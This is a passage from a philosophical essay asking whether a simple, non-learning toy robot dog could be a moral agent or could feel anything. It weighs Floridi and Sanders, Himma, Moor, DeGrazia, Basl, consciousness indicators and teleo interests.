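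The argument works only if the observer has seen everything that matters, and critics will say that the camera doesn't show what H and W understood and intended. Floridi replies that nobody can see intentions directly in people either, and that they matter only later, when one asks who deserves blame. Whichever side is right, the example doesn't support calling the toy dog a moral agent, because the toy dog only follows instructions, while Floridi says that H and W "were not simply following orders or predetermined instructions".

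Floridi and Sanders judge an agent's conduct by a threshold. An observer measures certain features of the agent's behaviour, a formula turns the measurements into a value, and the agent is morally good as long as the value stays within the threshold. People set the threshold using their own ethical judgement. For a program that filters email, the value could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly.

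A threshold for the toy dog could be at most two barks in the minute after a child first screams. The original dog exceeds this limit if the child screams three times in that minute. A dog that stays silent at loud sounds while it is excited keeps within the limit, as long as nobody pats it back to calm between screams.

This is a sensible way to test a toy, but it doesn't show that the toy is a moral agent, because a safety inspector could set a temperature limit for a kettle's handle in the same way. "Morally good" here means something close to "safe" or "working properly". Floridi seems to use moral terms in the same way when he discusses Menace. Most people would call a computer game a poor product if its opponent kept losing after a reasonable learning period. Floridi says that Menace, if sold as such an opponent, would be behaving unethically, partly because players might overestimate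 their own skill.

The account is more plausible once Floridi separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something good or bad if it is the source, but it is responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it also has the right intentional states. Floridi agrees that blaming a machine would be ridiculous, but he thinks people can still identify it as a source of evil and monitor, isolate or delete it. If every copy behaves the same way, the reasons for doing this to one apply to all.

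His examples of accountability without responsibility are a search-and-rescue dog, which saves lives but thinks the search is a game, and Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. He also mentions parents who correct children too young to be responsible. These examples show that someone can do good or harm without deserving praise or blame. But the dog, Oedipus and the children all have minds. The dog wants to find the person, for example, and Oedipus means to strike the man in front of him. The examples therefore don't show that something without a mind can be a moral agent.

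Floridi's comparison with a river is closer to the toy dog's case. He says that engineers who alter a harmful machine aren't punishing it, just as people who build higher banks to prevent a flood aren't punishing the river. But people can build the banks without calling the river a moral agent. Brey's term "moral factor" already covers a thing that contributes to harm and that people have reason to change. To show that "accountable" adds something, Floridi and Sanders would need a case in which people should treat an adaptable machine differently from a dangerous river, beyond redesigning it with more care.

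In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles also meet the three criteria, and he rejects the view that existing AI systems are agents in the way that people and other organisms are. If a tentacle can meet the criteria, they may apply to parts of agents, or to tools that agents use, as well as to agents themselves.

### The standard account

Most philosophers require more of a moral agent. Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* sets out the usual view, on which an agent is something that performs acts. People and dogs are agents, but a tree isn't, because growing leaves isn't an act. A moral agent must also be accountable for its behaviour under moral standards. Himma uses "accountable" and "morally responsible" to mean the same thing, so some of his disagreement with Floridi and Sanders is about how they use words.

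On the standard account, moral agency requires two general capacities. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which requires at least that one be the direct cause of what one does. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, he hasn't freely chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into four abilities:

1. understanding moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible";
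2. grasping basic moral principles, such as the principle that one shouldn't intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it;
3. noticing which facts make a principle relevant;
4. applying the principle correctly in clear cases.

A four-year-old's older sister might have all of these abilities in a simple form. She knows that it is wrong to scare people for fun, sees that the barking frightens her brother, and stops clapping. The toy dog has none of these abilities. It can't notice that a child is frightened, because its program receives a scream and a clap as the same signal. Nothing in its table represents fear or harm, so it has nothing to apply a principle to.

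The dog also lacks free choice. When its timer makes it lie down after thirty quiet seconds, the immediate cause is internal, which is enough for autonomy in Floridi and Sanders's sense. But the dog has not considered staying awake, and it has no reasons for preferring one option to the other.

Himma also argues that all these capacities presuppose consciousness. He says praise and blame make sense only for a being that can feel states such as pride and shame. Floridi can object that this is a condition for blaming something, which he already accepts, and not for identifying it as the source of a wrong. Other philosophers accept a demanding account of moral agency but deny that it requires consciousness. Jen Semler's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* argues that a being could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding without being conscious, according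 to the MINT Lab's summary.

Whether the toy dog is a moral agent doesn't depend on that dispute. If Semler is right, a machine might be a moral agent without feeling anything, but it would still need to understand moral reasons. The toy dog fails Semler's conditions as clearly as it fails Himma's. This helps the artefact view, because it is much easier to show that a table of nine entries contains no moral concepts than to show that it lacks consciousness.

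The toy dog would not qualify as a moral agent even if the standard for understanding were lower. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a range of views about what a moral agent must be able to do. A strong view associated with Kant requires the agent to be able to rise above its feelings and act for the sake of the moral law. The weakest view requires only that the agent can obey rules such as "stealing is wrong", even if it does so just from fear of punishment. The toy dog never steals, but that doesn't show that it obeys a rule, since a brick never steals either. Punishment can't deter the dog, because a smack closes the same switch as a pat.

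### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

People sometimes call a machine an "ethical agent" without meaning that it could do wrong. The philosopher James Moor distinguishes four uses of the term in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Philosophy Now, 2009). *How ethical is your ethical robot* (Robohub) summarises an earlier version of his scheme.

| Kind | What it takes | Is the toy dog one? |
|---|---|---|
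| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not | Yes |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designer built it to avoid bad effects | Only if its designer did so |
| Explicit ethical agent | It can reason about ethics | No |
| Full ethical agent | It has the features people usually ascribe to human moral agents, such as consciousness, intentionality and free will | No |

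A machine can easily qualify as an ethical impact agent. Moor's examples include a digital watch that helps its owner arrive on time and robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. The toy dog qualifies if it frightens or comforts a child.

Whether the dog is also an implicit ethical agent depends on its design. The original dog is at best a poor example. If the company removes the barking loop to protect children, the new dog is an implicit ethical agent. The change makes the dog safer but gives it no new understanding. If the company made the same change to save the battery instead, the table would be identical and only the designer's reason would differ.

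An explicit ethical agent would need to work with moral considerations in some form. Arvan's *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* uses the term "inhuman" for a type of machine that learns or executes moral rules without understanding them as people do. The toy dog doesn't meet even that description, because its rules are about pressure, noise and time. Its designer may have had a moral rule in mind, such as "don't upset children", but the program doesn't contain that rule.

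Moor's scheme is compatible with the artefact view. A toy dog can belong to two of his kinds, one defined by the machine's effects and the other by its designer's aims, and Johnson and Brey already allow that artefacts matter morally in both ways. The word "agent" can mislead, however. Even if the toy dog is an ethical impact agent, it does not follow that the dog bears some of the blame for the child's fright.

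### What learning would change

Floridi and Sanders exclude the toy dog because its rules never change, while Himma excludes it because it doesn't choose or understand anything. Altering the machine makes the difference clear. Suppose an engineer gives the dog a set of Menace-style beads for each state. The owner presses one button when she likes what the dog has done, which adds beads for that response, and another when she doesn't. After a few weeks, dogs in different homes behave differently, and one whose family laughs when people jump has come to bark at visitors.

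These dogs meet all three of Floridi and Sanders's criteria for an observer who watches them over several weeks. On their view, the dog that frightens visitors is then accountable for doing so, but not to blame. On Himma's view, this makes no important difference, because the dog still doesn't understand that frightening people is wrong, and adding more beads wouldn't change that.

Conversely, one can imagine a being that thinks carefully about right and wrong and acts on its conclusions, but whose ways of thinking and acting never change through experience. It might always keep its promises for good reasons and never learn a better way of keeping them. Such a being may be impossible, since thinking usually changes the thinker. If it existed, it could be a moral agent on the standard account, but Floridi and Sanders would have to say that it wasn't one at any level where its rules stayed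 the same. This is a reason to doubt that learning is what makes something a moral agent. Learning seems to matter mainly because people gain moral understanding through it.

Behdadi and Munthe (2020) think the debate has become stuck between standard conceptions of moral agency and functionalist ones, which judge a thing by what it does. They suggest asking instead how far such machines should be included in the practices by which people normally hold one another responsible. That question is fairly easy to answer for the toy dog. A company can inspect, recall and repair it, but there is no point in asking it for an apology or an explanation, because nothing anyone says can give it a reason to behave differently.

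The bead-trained dog's barking is harder to trace to its designer, who did not choose to make it bark at visitors and may not have expected any family to reward it for doing so. But Floridi says that treating a machine as a moral agent doesn't relieve its creator of responsibility. If the dog barks and a visitor falls on the stairs, even someone who calls the dog accountable has to ask why the designer let owners train it to bark at people, and why this family did.

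## Whether a machine that cannot learn could feel anything

The grandson may have wronged the toy dog when he kicked it, even if the dog itself cannot do wrong. Many philosophers think this depends on whether the dog can feel anything. They hold that people can wrong a being only if its life can go well or badly from its own point of view.

### From interests to sentience

DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, argues for this view in roughly three steps.

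1. A being has moral status only if people have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations respond to its interests.
2. A being has interests only if it can care what happens to it.
3. A being can care what happens to it only if it is sentient.

He understands sentience broadly, to include the capacity for satisfaction, frustration and any other form of caring. A robot with no sense of touch would be sentient if it minded getting a child to school late.

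DeGrazia also thinks that sentience is enough for moral status. Tormenting a cat for fun is wrong, and the harm to the cat is reason enough. The same reasoning would apply to a machine that could suffer, whatever it was made of.

The second step gives the main reason to deny that the toy dog has interests. A car needs oil to run, a painting needs protection from vandals to stay beautiful, and the moon needs not to be blown up. DeGrazia points out that none of them has interests, because none of them experiences what happens to it. The toy dog needs batteries in the same sense. DeGrazia treats a plant's need for water the same way, though some philosophers think plants do have interests.

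Consciousness alone isn't enough for moral status on this account. DeGrazia imagines a robot that thinks consciously and has aims of a sort, but has no moods and finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant. He concludes that nobody could do anything for its sake. The philosopher Frances Kamm objected that angels might feel neither pleasure nor displeasure and still prefer to act morally, so stopping them would frustrate an interest of theirs. DeGrazia replies that if the angels care about their aims, they are sentient after all, and if they don't, nothing can harm them. This is rather quick, because one can value an aim without feeling upset when it fails. He allows unconvinced readers to amend his view so that a conscious being with values also counts. Even the amended view would include the toy dog only if it were conscious.

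### Sensations that nobody minds

The philosopher John Basl distinguishes feeling something from minding it. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014), he imagines an artificial mind that can experience colours and do nothing else. It sees a red square, then darkness, then the square again, and has no emotional or other response. Destroying this mind might be a shame, since building it would be a great achievement, but Basl thinks it would not wrong the mind.

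Basl then considers pain. Hitting a real dog with a sledgehammer causes a painful sensation and an aversive attitude towards it, which he calls suffering. A being that had the sensation but was incapable of the attitude would be in the same position as the colour mind, even if it remembered its past sensations. Basl thinks that "psychological interests", his term for the interests something has because of its mental capacities, require a capacity for attitudes.

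Neurologists have described a rare condition, pain asymbolia, in which people say that a pinprick hurts but don't seem bothered by it. This suggests that a sensation can be pain even if the person feeling it doesn't mind it. If sensation and attitude can separate in this way, Basl is right to ask which of them matters. His answer is closer to DeGrazia's than it first appears, because a sensation that its owner doesn't mind at all is hardly an unpleasant experience. Their main disagreement is with people who think that any painful sensation gives its owner an interest in avoiding it.

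Basl faces a harder problem with things that seem good for people whatever their attitudes. He describes two men, Sam and Sham, whose lives are identical except that Sham's wife is secretly unfaithful and he will never find out. Basl thinks that Sam has the better life, even if Sham could truthfully say that he doesn't care. He argues that this doesn't show that something could be good for a being with no attitudes at all, because an authentic life is good only for beings with certain mental capacities. He doubts that having the concept of authenticity is enough. A self-driving car's program may have the concept of a stop sign in the sense that it reliably identifies them. Even if it had the concept of authenticity in that sense, it would be odd to say that being part of a simulation made it worse off.

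The toy dog reliably sorts noises into loud ones and others, so it might have one very thin concept. But it has nothing that works like minding a touch. A real dog that minds having its paw squeezed pulls the paw away and protects it afterwards. The toy's table contains no action that would end a touch or avoid the next one. If someone pats it steadily, it alternates between wagging its tail and whimpering, and does nothing to bring about one rather than the other.

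### Why a recorded whimper is poor evidence

Nobody can feel another person's pain, so people have to infer it. Basl lists three kinds of evidence for other minds: shared ancestry, similar bodies and similar behaviour. All three extend to animals, and they are stronger for animals that are more closely related and more similar to people. A real dog whimpers when someone treads on its paw, and it has nerves much like a person's, inherited from ancestors it shares with people. A toy dog has no nerves and shares no ancestors with people, so the only evidence that it feels pain is a whimper its designer chose.

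One can state the value of such evidence in numbers. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a commentary on how to assess machines, uses the standard rule for updating odds. Applied to a whimper, the rule is:

new odds of pain = old odds × P(whimper | pain) ÷ P(whimper | no pain)

For a real dog, the ratio on the right is well above 1, because dogs whimper far more often when they are in pain. According to the table, a working toy dog always whimpers when someone touches it while it is excited, whether or not it is in pain. Both probabilities are therefore 1, and so is their ratio, so hearing the whimper gives no reason to think pain more likely.

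Suppose a factory worker swaps two outputs by mistake, so that the toy whimpers at the first pat after waking and wags its tail at the next. The function δ, which determines the toy's next state, hasn't changed. Anyone who treats the whimper as a sign of pain would have to say that the pain has moved from one pat to the other, although the only change is which output the designer's table pairs with each touch.

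A defender of the toy could reply that a real dog's whimper can also be explained completely in terms of nerves and muscles, without reference to pain. That is a fair point, so showing that a table explains the toy's sound isn't enough to rule out feeling. But the toy's mechanism resembles a doorbell's, while the dog's resembles the one that accompanies pain in people, who can report their pain.

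Behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling when someone has built it into the machine. Basl notes that engineers can program a computer to say that it dislikes things, and that Apple's voice assistant Siri probably has "attitudes" of this sort. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) similarly distrust behavioural tests because developers can train an AI system to mimic people even though it works very differently. The toy dog's designer built the mimicry in directly, without any training.

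DeGrazia discusses an alternative test by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner, in which an interviewer asks a robot about ideas that seem hard to grasp without experience, such as life after death outside the body. A robot that passed despite having had little access to what people say about such ideas would be a good candidate for consciousness. The toy dog would fail, but a baby or a real dog would too, so failing is weak evidence that the toy lacks consciousness.

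Basl grants that there is no evidence either way about current machines, but adds that the same would then hold for toasters and corkscrews. Even if a machine had attitudes, people would not know what they were. The toy dog might hate being stroked or love whimpering. He argues that this ignorance would at least excuse people for ignoring a machine's psychological interests. Yet people know far more about how the toy dog works than about how a real dog works. They lack an agreed theory of which workings accompany feeling, so researchers have looked for signs of feeling that are compatible with several theories.

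### Learning as a marker of consciousness

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study how consciousness evolved, have proposed that one kind of learning can serve as a sign of consciousness. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* defines associative learning as forming an if-then link, either between a signal and something that already provokes a response, such as a buzzer and food, or between an action and its result, such as pressing a lever and getting food. The sign Ginsburg and Jablonka propose is *unlimited* associative learning, in which the possible links are so numerous that no animal could form them all in its lifetime.

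In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) divide this kind of learning into five abilities, all of which a pet dog could show.

- **Compound stimuli:** it learns what a certain jacket and a certain smell mean together.
- **Novel stimuli:** the combination can be one that it has never met and that triggers no reflex.
- **Second-order conditioning:** once the jacket means a walk, the dog learns that a creaking cupboard means the jacket.
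- **Trace conditioning:** it links a signal to something that happens after the signal has stopped.
- **Flexible values:** if walks start to end at the vet's, the jacket quickly loses its appeal.

The argument from learning to consciousness depends on eight further features, which Birch and colleagues expect most researchers to accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness in a living organism:

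1. making information from different sources available across the system;
2. perceiving whole objects as well as separate features;
3. attending selectively;
4. representing the world and one's own body;
5. integrating information over time;
6. evaluating things as good or bad;
7. acting through a body;
8. distinguishing oneself from everything else.

They argue that no animal could have evolved the five learning abilities without all eight features. For example, to learn about a compound stimulus, an animal has to bind the parts of the stimulus together, and to link two events separated in time, it has to retain information about the first. This strategy comes from research on the origin of life. Scientists disagree about what life is, but some use unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on an open-ended range of variations, as a sign that all the usual hallmarks of life are present.

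The proposal can be tested in people. An experimenter can flash an image and cover it with another so quickly that a volunteer never consciously sees the first. If Ginsburg and Jablonka are right, the volunteer may still learn a simple association with the hidden image, but not one in which a delay separates the image from the event paired with it.

*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of their book, confirms that simple learning is a poor marker of consciousness. It reports that people can learn a surprising amount about stimuli they don't consciously perceive, and cites experiments on subliminal fear conditioning. Furby's replaceable tricks faintly resemble the fifth ability, but the toy cannot combine the events it learns about or chain them together. The bead-trained dog that learns to bark at visitors is not a much stronger candidate for feeling. *Artificial Intelligence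 and Metazoan Nervous Systems* points out that building learning from feedback into a machine does not by itself establish that the machine feels anything.

The original toy dog has none of the five abilities, but this doesn't show that it is unconscious. Birch and colleagues call unlimited associative learning "only a positive marker", which they use to identify conscious animals, not to rule others out. They also designed it for evolved organisms, and accept that people might build a machine that had this kind of learning without the eight features.

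They think researchers can agree that a thing doesn't feel if it has none of the features in any well-supported set of sufficient conditions for feeling, much as everyone agrees that a sugar molecule isn't alive. Whether the toy dog is such a clear case depends on more than whether it can learn.

### Checking the toy dog against fourteen indicators

Butlin and colleagues provide a broader checklist of fourteen "indicator properties", derived from theories of consciousness and related proposals. They treat systems with more of these properties as better candidates for consciousness. They assume for practical purposes that computational functionalism is true, meaning that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues presented the method more formally in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025).

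The 2023 list draws on six sources:

- **Recurrent processing theory** holds that perception becomes conscious when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones.
- **Global workspace theory** holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space and reaches all the specialised parts of the mind.
- **Higher-order theories** require a mind to represent its own mental states. The version behind these indicators requires it to tell reliable perceptions from noise.
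- **Attention schema theory** requires a model of one's own attention.
- **Predictive processing** describes a mind that constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors.
- **Work on agency and embodiment** asks whether a system pursues goals and keeps track of how its outputs affect its inputs.

| Source | Indicator | Does the toy dog have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Repeated processing in the senses | Only loosely; its state affects its next state, but the sensors work in a single pass |
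| Recurrent processing | Organised, integrated perception | No; it registers a touch or a noise, never an object or a scene |
| Global workspace | Specialised parts that can work in parallel | Only loosely; it has a switch, a microphone and a timer |
| Global workspace | A limited workspace with selective attention | No; its memory is tiny, but nothing selects what deserves a place in it |
| Global workspace | Broadcast from the workspace to every part | No; the switch receives nothing back |
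| Global workspace | Attention that depends on the system's state and can consult parts in turn | No |
| Higher-order | Perception that is generative, top-down or noisy | Only loosely; its microphone circuit has some electrical noise |
| Higher-order | Monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise | No; the loudness threshold blocks quiet sounds but doesn't assess any perception |
| Higher-order | Action guided by beliefs that respond to this monitoring | No |
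| Higher-order | Sparse and smooth coding that creates a "quality space", in which experiences can be more or less alike | No; its three inputs are simply different |
| Attention schema | A predictive model of attention that helps to control it | No |
| Predictive processing | Senses that use predictive coding | No; it predicts nothing |
| Agency | Learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals | No |
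| Embodiment | A model of how outputs affect inputs, used in perception or control | No |

The toy dog has at most three of the fourteen indicators of consciousness, and only if they are interpreted generously. Butlin and colleagues suggest that these three may be necessary for consciousness yet do little in isolation to make it more likely.

The toy dog has a body and its microphone picks up its own bark, so the last entry may look unfair. But the dog has no model of how its output affects its input. Disconnecting the microphone whenever the speaker plays would stop the dog from setting itself off, without giving it such a model. By contrast, a person who turns her head can tell that the room hasn't moved.

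Only the agency indicator explicitly mentions learning. Butlin and colleagues take the requirement partly from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a system's output is an action only if the system's own sensitivity to the output's benefits explains it. An animal shows this sensitivity by learning to produce outputs that benefit it. A thermostat responds to cold and the toy dog barks because someone designed them to. Butlin and colleagues considered adding unlimited associative learning to the list but left it out, partly because an AI system might achieve it with a very different architecture from an animal's. A bead-style memory would give the toy dog at most one of the indicators it lacks.

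The indicators overlap, so the toy's failures are not all independent evidence against it. Meeting the predictive coding indicator, for instance, entails meeting two of the others. The verdicts also assume moderate readings of the theories. Butlin and colleagues acknowledge that surprisingly simple artificial systems could qualify on more liberal readings of some theories, and that the evidence doesn't clearly favour the moderate readings.

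Most of the fourteen indicators concern consciousness in general, while DeGrazia and Basl care about experiences that feel good or bad. A machine could have many of the indicators and still be like Basl's colour mind. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that Campero compiled a separate catalogue of computational indicators for pleasant and unpleasant experience in 2024. Furby complains when its hunger counter is low, but this may not indicate unpleasant experience, because the toy runs on batteries and feeding it changes only a number. Butlin and colleagues describe a similar system, which acts to keep an "energy measure" up although it would run just as well at zero, because someone else supplies its power.

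That difference matters to people who reject computational functionalism because they think only self-maintaining organisms can be conscious. They would deny that Furby had feelings whatever it computed, and the toy dog doesn't even have a hunger counter. Rejecting functionalism for this reason further weakens the case that the toy dog feels anything.

### Feeling without learning, and reacting without feeling

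The toy dog cannot learn, which would be strong evidence that it feels nothing if feeling required learning. People with dense amnesia provide a partial test, because they form almost no lasting memories of new events. Butlin and colleagues say that these patients seem to have a series of brief, disjointed experiences. A burn hurts such a patient even if he has forgotten it ten minutes later. But amnesic patients can usually still acquire some skills and conditioned responses, and they spent years learning before they lost their memory. They show that pain doesn't require a lasting memory of it, but they don't show that pain is possible without any capacity to learn.

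Suppose a drug stops all learning in a woman's brain for ten minutes by preventing any lasting change, but leaves its moment-to-moment activity alone, and she burns her hand during that time. It is hard to believe she would feel nothing. Her brain would still pass from state to state as anyone's does in pain, and only the later traces would be missing. Her earlier learning may have built the brain that makes the pain possible, so the example doesn't show that a being could feel without ever having learned. But if feeling depends on learning in that way, the learning can all have happened earlier.

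Some people use insects to argue in the other direction, from rigid behaviour to the absence of a mind. A digger wasp leaves its paralysed prey at the entrance to its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag the prey inside. When the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the prey a short distance during the inspection, the wasp brought it back and inspected the burrow again. Fabre could make it repeat this about forty times, which looks very like a toy following its table.

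However, Fabre also found wasps elsewhere that stopped repeating the inspection after a few trials. Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about new combinations of visual features and form second-order links between smells. Birch and colleagues conjecture that both insects have all five abilities, though they know of no hard evidence for all five together. A rigid routine in one task is therefore weak evidence that an insect can't learn, and weaker evidence that it can't feel. The toy dog differs from the wasp because it has no abilities beyond its routine.

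Withdrawal reflexes show that a reaction can occur without any feeling. Someone whose spinal cord has been completely severed at the chest cannot feel a pinprick on the foot, but the leg may still jerk away because the path from skin to muscle runs through the cord below the injury. An observer who saw only the leg might think the pinprick hurt. The toy dog's whimper is likewise a fixed response to a signal.

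The reflex shows that such a path can work without feeling, but not that it always does. Doctors can also ask the patient what he feels, which nobody can do with the toy. A lack of response isn't decisive either. *Consciousness in the Brain* notes that some patients who seem unresponsive to their doctors are conscious.

### How much the lack of learning counts

The rule for updating odds also shows why a good positive marker can be poor evidence when it is absent. For unlimited associative learning, the rule becomes:

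new odds of feeling = old odds × P(no such learning | feeling) ÷ P(no such learning | no feeling)

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all things that feel can learn in this way, and so can a tenth of things that don't. Finding that a machine can learn this way would multiply the odds that it feels by 0.5/0.1, or 5. Finding that it can't would multiply them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, a modest reduction. If 95% of things that feel had the ability, finding that a machine lacked it would multiply the odds by 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, a large reduction.

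So an inability to learn is evidence against feeling if learning is more common among things that feel than among things that don't. How strong that evidence is depends on how many things feel without being able to learn in this way, which nobody knows. The number is especially uncertain for machines, because to check it researchers would need examples they already knew to be conscious or unconscious. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* sensibly advises against treating the absence of any one controversial indicator as decisive disproof.

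The lack of learning has a clearer effect on the evidence for feeling. After someone kicks a real dog, it may avoid that person for weeks or refuse a path where it was hurt. This behaviour is among the best reasons to think that the kick was bad for the dog, especially if the dog gives up something it wants, such as food, to stay away. The toy dog could never provide such evidence, even if it had felt the kick, because the kick does not change its rules.

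Two machines that cannot learn can also differ greatly in how likely they are to feel. Like the toy dog, an extremely detailed simulation of a real dog's brain would be unable to learn if an engineer blocked all lasting changes in it. But someone who accepts computational functionalism should take seriously the possibility that the simulation feels pain, because it would perform nearly all the computations that go on in a dog that has just hurt its paw, while the toy dog performs almost none of them.

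This comparison also avoids the problem with adaptability, where the answer changed with the level of abstraction. Whether something hurts shouldn't depend on which description an observer prefers. The case for the toy dog feeling pain is weak because it has three states, and nothing in the way it moves between them resembles perceiving a harm or minding it.

The main reason to doubt that the toy dog feels anything is therefore how simple it is inside. Its inability to learn adds modestly to that doubt and rules out one of the main kinds of evidence that it does feel. On the leading scientific theories, the dog is very unlikely to feel anything, though this is not proof. Someone who still thinks that the grandson wronged the dog needs either a theory on which something this simple can have experiences or an account of moral status that doesn't require experience.

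## Theories that give even simple machines some moral standing

Acid is bad for a maple tree, and sunlight and water are good for it, although as far as anyone knows the tree feels nothing. If a tree's life can go well or badly without experience, perhaps a toy robot dog's existence can too.

### Interests without a mind

Many philosophers who tie interests to consciousness reject the idea that a maple has interests. Basl describes two ways of doing this in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*. Peter Singer thinks it is incoherent to say that anything is good or bad for a mindless organism. Joel Feinberg thinks such statements are really about what is good for beings with minds, so acid is bad for the maple only because people want maples to grow. Basl answers Feinberg with the example of weed killer, which people find useful because it is bad for weeds. This would be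 hard to explain if "bad for weeds" meant "bad for us". He admits that the way people talk is only a starting point.

He also distinguishes having an interest in something from taking an interest in it. A smoker may have an interest in quitting without taking any interest in it. Similarly, a maple might have interests even though it can't take an interest in anything.

Anyone who claims that mindless organisms have interests needs a basis for those interests that isn't arbitrary. Basl finds one in function. A heart that fails to pump blood is defective, but one that beats quietly is not, because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping blood, not for making noise. Pumping is therefore the heart's end, though no mind gave it one. A maple's leaves and roots have ends in the same way. An organism's interests are served by whatever promotes its ends and harmed by whatever frustrates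 them. Basl calls these teleo interests.

Machines fit this account easily, since someone chose each part for what it does. The toy dog's switch is there to detect touches and its speaker to make sounds. If a leaking battery corrodes the switch, that is bad for the dog, just as acid is bad for the maple.

The grandson's kick is a less obvious case. If it broke the switch, it frustrated one of the dog's ends. If it did no damage, it closed the switch and made the dog whimper, as its parts are meant to do. A harmless kick therefore serves the toy's teleo interests as well as a pat does, and this theory doesn't support the view that the whimper showed the boy had wronged the dog.

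### Ends that come from people

Environmental ethicists who defend the interests of plants have mostly denied that artefacts have interests, because they think a machine's ends are really ours. Basl thinks this objection conflates two separate complaints.

One is that machines exist only because people have a use for them, which he calls use-derivativeness. But the same is true of crops, and a drought would still be bad for a field of corn that the farmer had abandoned.

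The other objection, explanatory derivativeness, is that nobody can explain a machine's ends without mentioning someone's intentions. Basl replies that a parent may strongly influence a child's choice of career, yet a promotion in that career still benefits the child. He adds that what early humans wanted partly shaped modern dogs. If being shaped by others' intentions meant that a thing had no interests, many plants and animals would have none.

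The example of the child is weaker than that of corn, because she has a mind with which to make the ambition her own and the toy dog has nothing comparable. Corn has no mind either, but a critic can say that farmers only altered a plant that already had ends. A plant assembled from scratch in a laboratory would avoid that objection. It would be strange to hold that drought was bad for a wild plant but not for an exact copy made in a laboratory, and that counts in Basl's favour.

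He concludes that if mindless organisms have teleo interests, mindless machines have them too, but this doesn't commit him to saying that either has them. Someone who finds it absurd that a corkscrew has interests can accept the same conditional and conclude that maples have none.

Serving a thing's ends may not make it better off, either. The parts of a firework serve the end of exploding, so being lit would seem to be in the firework's interest, even though it destroys the firework. A defender could reply that Pacific salmon also die after achieving one of their ends, spawning. But some philosophers, whose arguments Basl mentions, hold that "good for" in such cases means only "helps to achieve this end" and implies nothing about welfare. If they are right, the toy dog has ends but no welfare, and so isn't a moral patient.

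### How much teleo interests would matter

Basl argues that even if the toy dog has teleo interests, people may still ignore them in practice. People usually use machines for their intended purposes, so the two sets of interests normally don't conflict. He allows for exceptions, such as a driver who brakes so hard and so often that the brakes wear out. When there is a conflict, he thinks people's legitimate psychological interests take priority. For example, someone who doesn't want children may have a healthy reproductive system disabled, although this frustrates the ends of the organs.

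To show that numbers make no difference, he imagines biologists who grow and then destroy a million trees to learn about the origins of plant life. He thinks the experiment is permissible if it has no bad side effects, and he infers that people may recycle their computers "with impunity".

This example shows less than Basl needs. If moral weights add up, judging the experiment permissible implies only that the knowledge weighs at least as much as the combined interests of a million trees. The weight of each tree's interests could still be tiny but greater than zero, in which case enough trees would outweigh the knowledge. Basl also concedes that he has little to say to someone who thinks the experiment would be wrong, since any thought experiment he could offer would beg the question.

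His argument also covers only *legitimate* psychological interests. He accepts that teleo interests might count against destroying things for no good reason, but replies that few people want to destroy a million computers or trees, and that doing so would be wrong on other grounds. This reply is less convincing if the grandson owns the dog, is alone in the house, and smashes it out of boredom. If teleo interests have any weight, the grandson has a reason not to smash it, though even curiosity about what is inside might outweigh that reason. On this theory, the artefact view is mistaken in claiming that nobody can wrong the dog, but a family that believed the artefact view would almost never act differently from one that accepted this theory.

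### Worth for everything that exists

Floridi goes further in *The Ethics of Information* and drops the requirement that a thing have ends. He starts from the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor's argument that a thing deserves moral respect only if it has a good of its own, meaning that it can be benefited or harmed. Floridi objects that this leaves out too much. The two giant Buddha statues near Bamiyan would deserve no respect in their own right, and neither would God, if God exists, since nobody can harm God. He therefore replaces "benefited or harmed" with "enhanced or damaged". Spiders, stones and databases can all be damaged, and he regards each as a coherent body of information with some worth of its own, a worth he denies only to logical contradictions.

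Floridi also reaches this view by relaxing the requirements for moral respect in stages, each time asking for a reason to exclude things rather than to include them. If only free and rational beings deserved respect, a woman born with no capacity for free action would deserve none. Most people reject that, so perhaps being alive is enough. But in the *Iliad*, Apollo condemns Achilles for abusing Hector's corpse, which suggests that being alive isn't necessary either. Floridi thinks the process stops only at the property everything shares, being an informational object.

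The step in the argument about Hector's corpse is doubtful. Hector had wishes about his burial, and his father wanted the body back. These are good reasons not to abuse the corpse, even if corpses have no worth in themselves.

Floridi argues that it is wrong to cause what he calls metaphysical entropy, the destruction or impoverishment of things. (He regrets the name, because readers confuse it with entropy in physics.) Smashing the toy dog for no reason would be wrong in this way, even if nobody minds, and so would smashing a kettle. The minimal worth Floridi grants the dog therefore gives no reason to treat it more gently than any other household object, and it can't explain why people hesitate to hit the dog but not the kettle. It also doesn't give the dog interests, because Floridi bases wrongness on damage rather than harm.

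### The charge that this guides no choice

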